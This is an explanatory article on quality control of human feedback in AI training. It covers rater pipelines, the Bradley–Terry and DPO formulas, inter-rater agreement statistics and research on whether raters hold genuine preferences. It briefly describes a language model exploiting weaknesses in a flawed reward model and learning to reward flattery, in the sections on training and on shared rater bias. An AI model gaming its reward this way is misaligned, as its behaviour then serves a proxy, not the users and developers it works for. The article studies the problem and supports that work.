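# Quality control of human feedback and reward models used to shape AI values

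## How does human feedback become part of an AI system's values?

In the training of AI language models, human feedback consists of people's judgments of a model's answers. Raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. The developer then trains the model to produce more answers of the kind the raters preferred. This feedback is needed because a model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but doesn't make it reliably follow requests or admit mistakes. Nobody knows how to write such qualities as a formula for a computer to maximise, but most people can say which of two replies is better. Doing this is far easier than writing a good reply from scratch, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives as a core reason such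 data works so well.

A model's "values" here are regularities in its behaviour, such as whether it flatters users or points out flaws in their business plans. These regularities come from many thousands of small judgments, rather than from developers specifying each value directly. Each judgment makes one kind of answer slightly more likely and another slightly less likely.

OpenAI made the method a standard part of its products in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a retrained version of its GPT-3 model. The research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes human preferences as the "reward signal" for the training. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original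 GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The retraining used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first training, and 40 contractors supplied the judgments. By September 2026, OpenAI's projects could involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in Cox's 404 Media report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026).

### From the rater's screen to a label

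*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked instruction guides and real prompts to describe one of those projects, in which hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, shown without the username but sometimes with a summary of what that person has used the chatbot for before. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. The contractor's summary probably works as a check on comprehension, since it shows whether they have misread the request and will therefore misjudge the answers.

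The guides describe an excellent answer as one that reflects an understanding of the user's intent, is accurate and helpful, and reads as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers also look out for condescension, emojis, "AI-speak" and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The chatbot must not claim to have a human life, so an answer that begins "as a chef, I like to" breaks the rules.

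Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. In answer A, the AI identifies two weak paragraphs and suggests fixes. In answer B, it calls the letter wonderful and says it knows how nerve-racking a job hunt can be. A rater who follows the guide prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair, the basic unit of the data.

Developers record raters' judgments in several ways. Raters may score each answer separately, perhaps from 1 to 5, but the most common method, according to Lambert, is a scale comparing two answers, from "A much better" to "B much better". Some early work used eight steps, which forces a choice because there is no midpoint. Raters may also rank several answers, and the ranking can be broken down into pairs, so four ranked answers yield six pairs. In all these comparisons, "better" means only better than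 the other answer shown. Even if both answers are wrong, the model can still learn from the pair if the rater correctly picks the less wrong one.

### From labels to scores

This account of the remaining steps follows OpenAI's 2022 outline, and OpenAI may well handle the Lily ratings differently now. Raters cannot judge every answer a model will produce, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes how reward models are usually built. Engineers take a language model that has already had its first training and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. That number, written r, is the answer's score.

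Raters never supply such a number themselves, and the link between their choices and the scores is an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If raters choose A 80% of the time, then exp(−(rA − rB)) must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25, so the gap rA − rB is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A 90% preference needs a gap of about 2.20. Because the probability depends only on the gap, scores of 3.39 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 101.39 and 100. A reward model's score for one answer therefore doesn't indicate its quality unless it is compared with another score.

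Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the model scores both answers, and the training procedure widens the gap in favour of the one the rater chose. The strength of this push equals one minus the probability the model already gave to that choice. If the model gives one answer an 80% chance of being chosen, a label that agrees pushes with a strength of 0.2, and a label that disagrees pushes with a strength of 0.8. A careless label on an easy pair like this one therefore pushes four times as hard as a correct one.

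The formula also does not distinguish inconsistent individual choices from disagreement between people. An 80% preference for A over B might come from people who each choose A four times in five, or from a population in which four people in five always choose A and the fifth always chooses B. The gap between the scores is 1.39 in both cases.

### From scores to a changed model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the labels influence the language model through the reward model. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well. Liu and colleagues define the goal as the average score minus a penalty, τ × KL, where KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the starting model's and τ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the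 model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. No rater takes part at this stage. The cover-letter judgment now affects replies about business plans, poems and medical worries that no rater has seen, to the extent that the reward model has generalised from it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. The model that best meets the RLHF goal gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives r as τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for both answers in a pair. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the labels can train the language model directly. With τ set to 1, an 80% preference for A corresponds to a model in which the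 odds of A against B are four times what they were at the start. RLHF produces a reward model that a developer can test before using it, but DPO does not, which makes the process harder to check.

OpenAI said in 2022 that training had aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of its labelers and of the researchers who instructed them, with some influence from customers and company policy. OpenAI added that this did not guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group.

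### Sources of feedback now in use

Like OpenAI, other developers rely on people. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review for users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors help to improve its training data. Paid reading of chats is one of several sources of feedback that developers combine.

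- Hired raters judge answers by the task or by the hour. One freelancer told Nieman Lab that most projects on the platform Outlier paid $17 to $20 an hour; the reported rate at Project Lily was above $50.
- Experts judge work that a general rater could not. The training company Mercor hires people for their professional judgment, and Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes recruits who write the prompt, the ideal answer and a checklist that defines it.
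- Ordinary users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two replies. Some companies train on these choices, and others use them only to compare models.
- AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of a person, cost less. Lambert observes that many teams new to the field skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.
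- Written principles set out in ordinary language how a model should behave, and an AI judge can then apply them to pairs of answers. Anthropic calls its set a constitution.
- Rubrics are narrower checklists for one task. For a cover letter, a rater might check that it mentions the experience the job description asks for and strikes the right tone.

In a few domains, software can label the pair in place of a person, for example by checking whether a sum is right or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g.

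### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

A village baking contest has most of the same problems as human feedback. Tasters receive two slices at a time and name the better cake. Their judgments are reliable if they give the same verdict when served the same pair again, and valid if the verdict reflects flavour, which is what the contest is supposed to reward. Occasionally a steward swaps two plates or misreads a card. These mistakes are random label noise because they have nothing to do with the cakes. If the tasters keep choosing whichever cake has more icing, that is systematic bias, and they may be perfectly reliable but still choose the wrong cake.

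Random errors and shared biases affect a score differently. If 80% of raters would prefer A in a pair, but one label in ten is flipped by accident, A receives 74% of the labels and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.39 to about 1.05. A still scores higher, and more labels will make that order more certain. A bias towards long or flattering answers can reverse the order, and more labels from the same raters will only make the developer more confident in the mistake.

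Two other tasters at the contest fit neither description. One has a heavy cold and can't taste anything, but names a cake because the card requires it, so the vote carries no information about the cakes. The other prefers lemon to chocolate and disagrees with a neighbour, though neither of them is wrong. All these votes look alike on the scorecards, as do their counterparts in a preference dataset, and much of quality control consists of telling them apart.

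A label's validity also depends on how a developer uses it. According to Tech Times UK, Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. Their ratings may therefore measure tone well but accuracy poorly, and a reward model trained on them as if they measured overall quality would give too much weight to tone and too little to accuracy.

### Where the pipeline can lose quality

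Problems can start with the instructions raters are given. A Lily reviewer complained that the rules shift constantly and often clash. A rater of Google's AI told The Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, that guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently. Two conscientious raters working from different versions of a guide will disagree, and the data will show the disagreement but not its cause. These are single accounts from anonymous workers, so they establish that the problem occurs but give little evidence of how often.

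Companies screen and train raters. One recruit, writing in The Spinoff, described being paid $350 for seven or eight hours of onboarding. It included long documents on rating answers for accuracy, style and safety, and ended with an assessment. Screening cannot guarantee that raters will make an effort afterwards. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst. Other contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. In Lambert's account of a typical small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones, because the instructions are still being refined.

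Aggregation, which turns raw judgments into one training label, discards information even when every rater has done well. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the eight-step scale to "A" or "B", so slight and strong preferences count equally in training. Merging several raters' judgments into one can similarly erase minority views.

The reward model then has to generalise from a limited sample, and it can learn biases that no one intended. Lambert describes one called prefix bias, in which the opening words of an answer disproportionately affect the model's preference. Finally, during training, the language model can learn to score well on a flawed reward model at the expense of the people whose preferences the reward model is meant to represent.

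### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check very little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Twelve of the points concern how a company acquires its training data, and three of those cover data that people create specifically for training: its main sources, the instructions for producing it, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The companies averaged 31% on the twelve points. IBM scored 100%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero. OpenAI's 8% is one point in twelve, so it must have missed at least two of the three points on human-made data.

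Disclosure does not seem to be improving. The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a mean overall score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year, though the researchers had also made several questions stricter.

Companies that release open models are hardly more open on this point. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of such data. Companies withhold the data partly because vendors' default terms often forbid customers to publish what they buy. Outsiders also don't know what mixture of human and AI judgments went into the latest models. OpenAI did release the instructions it gave to InstructGPT's raters, while the guides for Project Lily were leaked.

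## How is agreement between raters measured, and what does the figure show?

The simplest way to check human feedback is to give two raters the same pairs of answers and count how often they choose the same one. Percent agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of pairs. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how reliable the raters are, because two people who tossed a coin for every pair would still match about half the time.

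Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each chooses A half the time, we would expect them to both choose A on 25 pairs by chance and both choose B on another 25. Pe is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. If each chooses A 75% of the time, Pe rises to 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, and kappa is only 0.075/0.375, or 0.20. The lower kappa makes sense if A is the answer shown first, since raters who habitually pick the first answer will often agree without comparing the two.

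The same correction can be too large when one label is rare for a good reason. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered yes to one yes-or-no item, "Complete", only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, although that value and the 11.8% together imply that raters agreed about 88% of the time. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846 on the same answers. Kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each label.

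### Scales and larger groups of raters

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, which suits a choice between A and B but ignores how far apart the ratings are when raters use a scale. Weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. In its quadratic form, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so the penalty for ratings of 1 and 5 is sixteen times the penalty for ratings of 1 and 2.

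Weighted kappa works well for scores but less well for preferences. On a scale that runs from −3 ("A much better") to +3 ("B much better") with no zero, two raters who slightly prefer opposite answers are two points apart. So are two raters who both prefer B, one slightly and one strongly. If the penalty is based on these distances, weighted kappa treats the two cases as equally bad, even though the raters disagree about which answer is better only in the first case.

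Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, notes that alpha works for categories, ranks or numbers, with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It therefore suits large projects in which each rater sees only a fraction of the items. With two raters and two labels, alpha comes very close to Cohen's kappa. In the second example above, alpha is 0.204. Fleiss' kappa also handles more than two raters, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

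Researchers often call a kappa "fair", "moderate" or "substantial" by its range, though James points out that there are no agreed cut-offs. Under Krippendorff's own stricter rule, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable for drawing conclusions.

### Published figures

People usually quote an agreement rate of about 73% for human feedback, which comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The labelers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not make raters more alike.

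Later work mostly reports measures that correct for chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained the individual labels behind two open datasets, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built a test set for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

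| Data | What each rater judged | Measure | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Order of several answers, from best to worst | Percent agreement | 72.6% and 77.3% | No correction for chance |
| MultiPref | Which of two answers is better, and by how much; ties allowed | Weighted kappa | 0.268 | Four raters per pair |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5; the gap serves as the preference | Weighted kappa | 0.389 | Three to five raters; includes disputed pairs that the public release left out |
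| Toxicity ratings | Toxicity of one answer, on a five-point scale | Alpha | 0.33 to 0.44 | Calculated within one demographic group at a time |
| Omni-Reward | Which of two outputs better meets a written criterion; ties allowed | Alpha | 0.701 | Three raters; the team discarded 38% of samples |

These results cannot be ranked against each other. If InstructGPT's labelers chose each answer in a pair equally often, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. MultiPref's 0.268 is not directly comparable because it also counts ties and differences in the strength of a preference. The toxicity figures measure agreement among people who share a characteristic, such as being conservative (0.33) or Black (0.44). Since agreement was low even within these groups, differences between them cannot be the main source of disagreement.

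Some well-known data may be less reliable than InstructGPT's. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters judged pairs that already had labels. They matched the original labels 59% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, and their alpha was 0.25. In 2022, Bai and co-authors reported a similar 63% agreement with their own raters.

### How discarding disputed items raises the figure

Measured agreement can depend heavily on which data a developer discards, as NVIDIA's figures for its HelpSteer data show. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge each pair on the scale from −3 to +3. Weighted kappa for the raw judgments was 0.489. The team then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three spanned more than two points. For example, a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3 would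 be dropped because its three most similar labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Kappa rose to 0.843 after these steps, and to 0.878 after the team also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples.

The last figure is higher than the first because the least similar labels were dropped, not because any rater became more careful. If five raters chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match. Keeping the three most similar labels would then produce 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the data contain no information.

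Some of the rise in agreement at NVIDIA may reflect better judging. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that weighted kappa for the helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines on awkward cases. Over the same period, the vendor removed raters it did not trust and the team kept only the three labels that agreed most closely, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from better judging and how much from heavier filtering. A last round of filtering brought kappa to 0.791, by which point NVIDIA and its vendor had excluded about half of all the annotations. The next dataset in the series has a kappa of 0.890, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes partly to the same kind of filtering.

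Filtering can still be worthwhile, since contradictory labels may make a reward model less accurate. But the final kappa measures agreement only on the labels that were kept, and users will still send the kinds of requests that raters disagreed about.

Jin and colleagues removed 23% of Omni-Reward's samples because the written criteria were too vague or too specific, and only 15% because the raters could not agree on a winner, which makes the 38% total less suspicious. They do not say whether they calculated alpha before or after the removal. Alpha is probably high in large part because the three raters were PhD students from the research team, and each judged the outputs against one explicit criterion instead of deciding which was better overall.

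### The limit on a reward model's measured accuracy

Developers often test a reward model by checking how many of the raters' choices it predicts. Disagreement limits this score, because when two raters choose differently, no prediction can match both. The size of the limit follows from a short calculation, if every pair has a right answer and each rater misses it with the same probability, e, independently of the others. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

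P = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2P − 1)) / 2

If P is 0.73, √(2P − 1) is about 0.68 and e is about 0.16. A reward model that always identified the better answer would therefore match a single rater's label only about 84% of the time. It would match the majority vote of three such raters about 93% of the time, because that is how often the majority would be right.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers. Under the assumptions above, and if the models' mistakes were also independent of the labelers' mistakes, matching 72.4% of the labelers' choices means that the models picked the right answer about 83% of the time.

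Many researchers have treated agreement between raters as the ceiling on a model's performance, which would put the limit at 73%. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested that belief with simulated raters who applied the same rule but made random errors. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with the raters at a kappa of about 0.35, while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.16, because the model had learned the rule without the errors. The model could still outperform the raters when they had different thresholds for saying yes, but it did worse than they did when it lacked a feature that mattered enough to their decisions.

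The advantage is smaller in real data. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. The AI judge's weighted kappa with the majority was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. This comparison favours the AI judge because, as *What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains, averaging raters removes their individual quirks, so a judge can agree with the average more than two experts agree with each other without being better than either. It is fairer to compare the AI judge with one person at a time. Those kappas ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, while the average between two people was 0.531.

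### Where the assumptions fail

The 84% limit assumes that every pair is equally hard. If 46% of pairs were so easy that all raters agreed, and raters chose at random on the other 54%, they would still agree 73% of the time overall. But no model could match more than 73% of their labels, so InstructGPT's 72.4% would be close to the maximum. Differences between raters raise the limit. If one rater never erred and another erred 27% of the time, they would also agree on 73% of pairs, but a perfect model would match 86.5% of their combined labels.

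*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, provides a rough test of the equal-difficulty assumption. Its labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers about as often. Under the assumption, the majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from toss-ups, the majority would agree with a researcher no more often than one labeler would. The actual figure was 77%, close to the first prediction. But difficulty did vary. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest.

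Independence is a riskier assumption, because raters who share a bias make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one pair in ten, a flattering but worse answer appeals to all the raters, and each chooses it 84% of the time. Their agreement stays at 73%, so it doesn't reveal the problem. But a model that had learned to reward flattery would now match 84% of the labels and score higher than a model that always picked the better answer, which would match only 77%.

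Above all, the calculation assumes that a right answer exists. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, criticises this assumption in machine learning generally, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also questions whether a rater always has a preference to report. Like the Bradley–Terry gap, an agreement figure can be the same whether people make mistakes or have different preferences: if 84% of people prefer a short reply and 16% a detailed one, two people chosen at random will still agree 73% of the time. The 84% limit still holds arithmetically, but it is then the share of people a model can satisfy by always giving the reply the majority prefers, so the remaining 16% is not an error rate.

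### Agreement on the wrong thing, and careful disagreement

High agreement is evidence of reliability, but not of validity. If a guide told raters to prefer the cover-letter reply with fewer spelling mistakes, they would agree almost perfectly without considering whether the advice was useful. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement in this way, and that tight deadlines can too, by pushing raters towards the same shortcuts. Increased agreement after discussion is also hard to interpret. When the researchers on the summary project talked comparisons over, their agreement rose to about 95%, but this may be because they spotted details that one of them had missed or because the more confident researcher prevailed.

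Even careful raters can have low agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts on eight qualities. The psychiatrists used a detailed rubric, which they had practised with together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor.

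Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, with an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high rating required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4. Alpha fell below zero because the two differed on almost every reply, and by more than randomly shuffled ratings would have.

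The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show how consistently each would have scored the same reply again. But their ratings differed in the same direction nearly every time, whereas carelessness would have produced differences in both directions. More practice with the rubric might have brought the scores closer together, but only if one psychiatrist had given up a considered view of what an AI should do for a person in distress.

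## Do raters hold the preferences they report?

The psychiatrists disagreed because each had a considered view. A rater may also have no view at all, and the interface will record a choice anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is a common problem. In their account, developers who train on human feedback make three assumptions:

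1. The rater has a preference about the answers.
2. The task captures that preference.
3. When raters disagree, combining their judgments recovers the right verdict.

Other researchers have already challenged the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first two often fail, and that developers should check them first, because no way of combining judgments can recover a preference that nobody held. They accept that the assumptions are reasonable when one answer is plainly better, but they worry more about judgments of whether a reply is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive, since raters may understand these words differently or may never have thought about the matter.

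### Answers without opinions

Political surveys provide the classic evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

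Converse found that first-round answers predicted third-round answers just as well as second-round answers did. If people had been changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. The result is what we would expect if some people never changed their minds and everyone else answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, on which less than a fifth of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

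If the model is right, more people guess than contradict themselves, because someone who tosses a coin gives the same answer twice half the time. If 13 people in 20 give the same answer twice, only 6 need to have a real opinion, because 7 of the other 14 will match by luck. Even after three rounds, a quarter of the guessers will look consistent.

The questions might also have been badly written. To test this, Converse looked at people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews, and found that their answers to the standard question on it were much more stable. The same question was therefore reliable only for people who cared about the subject. The same could be true of a rating task, although Ghafouri and colleagues concede that two concrete answers often give a rater more to base a judgment on than an abstract policy question does.

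### Preferences formed during the task

Other people do have a preference when they answer, but they form it during the task and might have formed a different one if asked differently. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence, much of it from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students were shown pairs of bets and chose one from each pair. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of them set a higher price on the risky one.

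The students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Random slips cannot explain this difference, because they would have produced about as many reversals in each direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little, but give more weight to the odds when they choose. Careful thought didn't prevent reversals. In a later experiment, 14 people received lengthy instructions and played for real money, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. According to Slovic, sceptical economists who repeated the research found reversals too, until some of them used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

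Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 1971 result as a conflict between choosing and rating on a numerical scale, but the students set prices, which raters of AI answers never do. Slovic's review includes a closer parallel from road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. Slovic concludes that people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they match or score the options. If raters do this too, they might judge two replies about a cover letter almost entirely on honesty when comparing them directly, but give more credit for warmth when scoring them separately.

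Asking raters to explain their choices doesn't settle whether they had a preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI replies and justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected reply as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One person chose a reply that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected reply, which said Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

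Wu takes the result as evidence that the task itself shapes preferences. But participants could not see the two replies side by side when they wrote their justifications, so they may have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which reply they chose. Some justifications fit the original choice better than the swapped one. The experiment gives a more convincing reason to be wary of written justifications, since people can write a fluent one for an answer they rejected.

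### Four kinds of response and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

- A *non-attitude* comes from a rater with no preference, like the taster with a heavy cold. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms during the task from whatever stands out. It contains some information but may not hold in another context, so developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the way they ask.
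- A *measurement artifact* results from a failure in the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the rater values, even if the rater's view is not fully settled. It is suitable for training.

One answer cannot reveal its own type, so the researchers propose four tests of whether a rater is consistent:

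- *Temporal consistency*: does the rater judge the same item in the same way later?
- *Framing consistency*: does the judgment survive a change of wording that keeps the meaning?
- *Order consistency*: does the rater choose the same answer after the two change places?
- *Cross-item consistency*: does the rater take a similar position on different items that involve the same value?

When raters choose between A and B, each of the first three tests measures the share of items on which a rater repeats the choice. Random answers would score about 0.5. For ratings out of 100, the researchers suggest counting two scores as the same if they are within about 15 points. They interpret low temporal consistency as a sign of non-attitudes and low framing consistency as a sign of constructed preferences.

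A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" can pass all four tests. This rater will prefer the reply that calls the cover letter wonderful both today and next week, even if the replies swap places or the user words the request differently. The rater will also choose the more comforting reply to other requests. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of replies a 2 would probably have passed as well. The tests compare a rater's answers only with one another, so they cannot show that the rater and the developer understand the question differently. To find such differences, a developer can interview raters about what they think the criteria mean, or look for items that different groups seem to interpret differently.

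### Evidence from two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). People in many countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated replies to near-identical prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs (20%).

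That figure is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, the person may have thought one reply was better. In an appendix, the researchers report a far higher rate at the same similarity threshold (54.9% of 43,933 pairs) but don't explain the difference. PRISM's participants saw up to four replies to each opening prompt, so this larger set may consist mostly of different replies to the same prompt.

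For a stricter test, the researchers took the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical and classified them by type.

| Type | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
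| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent. They do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the table cannot show how common non-attitudes are. Some of the repeats may also have been rated at the same time. In the later turns of a conversation, according to Kirk and colleagues, participants rated two replies from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same stock phrase twice.

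The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about them, then presented this pattern as support for their scheme. Only four of the 44 cases concern contested values, where the researchers think the problem matters most. Greetings are probably so common among the cases because chatbots seldom give the same long reply twice.

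PluriHarms provides a clearer test of whether wording changes ratings. In this dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers searched for similar requests and found seven pairs. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and decided which request was worse in the other four. For the equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a version with different technical terms.

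Three pairs are a small basis for a general claim, and it is debatable whether the questions in each pair are equivalent. In one pair, the questions are what degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs hold and where its chief executive went to college. These questions differ but are equally harmless, and only 5% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. On the other two pairs, about reactors and software vulnerabilities, 23% did.

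The difference between those two pairs matters for training. The average scores for the software requests were only one point apart, so individual swings largely cancelled out. The averages for the reactor requests were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would make each average steadier but would not remove that 15-point gap.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of each rater's scores on a topic, such as self-harm, by the variance of random draws from all that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within a topic as they do overall. They split the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, either from everyone or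 from one half.

The 18.6% is hard to verify because the researchers don't give the total number of prompts. They count 17 flipped prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the raters and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. They also don't report how many verdicts would flip if they removed half the raters at random, which would change some close votes too. The more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers describe the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

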